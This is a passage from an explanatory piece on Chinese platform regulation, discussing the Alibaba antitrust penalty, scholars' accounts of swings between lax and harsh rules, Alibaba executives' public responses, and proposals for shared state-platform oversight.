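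The state had also been slow to act. Kawashima (2022), a legal scholar at Kobe University, notes that people had regarded China's big platforms as a "sanctuary" from antitrust law until the leadership changed course in December 2020. Zhang (2021), in *Agility Over Stability*, argues that Chinese regulation swings between very lax and very harsh because power sits with top leaders who are chronically short of information. If Zhang is right, writing rules jointly with companies might warn leaders of problems earlier, but only if the companies pass on information that hurts them, and Alibaba had little reason to report its own exclusivity demands.

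No reply by Gao to the penalty has been found, and it is not certain that he still ran AliResearch by then. The nearest comment from Alibaba came earlier, in November 2020, when its chief executive, Daniel Zhang, called the draft antitrust guidelines for platforms "timely and necessary", according to The Standard's *Alibaba boss Daniel Zhang praises China*. Regulators had halted the stock market debut of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, that same month, which gave him good reason to avoid criticizing them.

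The case is a strong argument against letting a platform judge its own treatment of competitors. It is much less relevant to whether platforms should check for fakes or settle disputes between buyers and sellers, where their interests are closer to the public's and the state has few alternatives. In a review of about ten years of Chinese platform regulation, Chen Hongmin and colleagues propose that the state be lenient about a platform's size and strict about its conduct. That would let Alibaba stay large but forbid what it did to its merchants. Official policy has since moved back towards sharing regulatory work with platforms. By January 2025 the government was looking for a model that combined state oversight with self-management by platforms, according to Caixin Global's *Tightening the Rulebook to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025).
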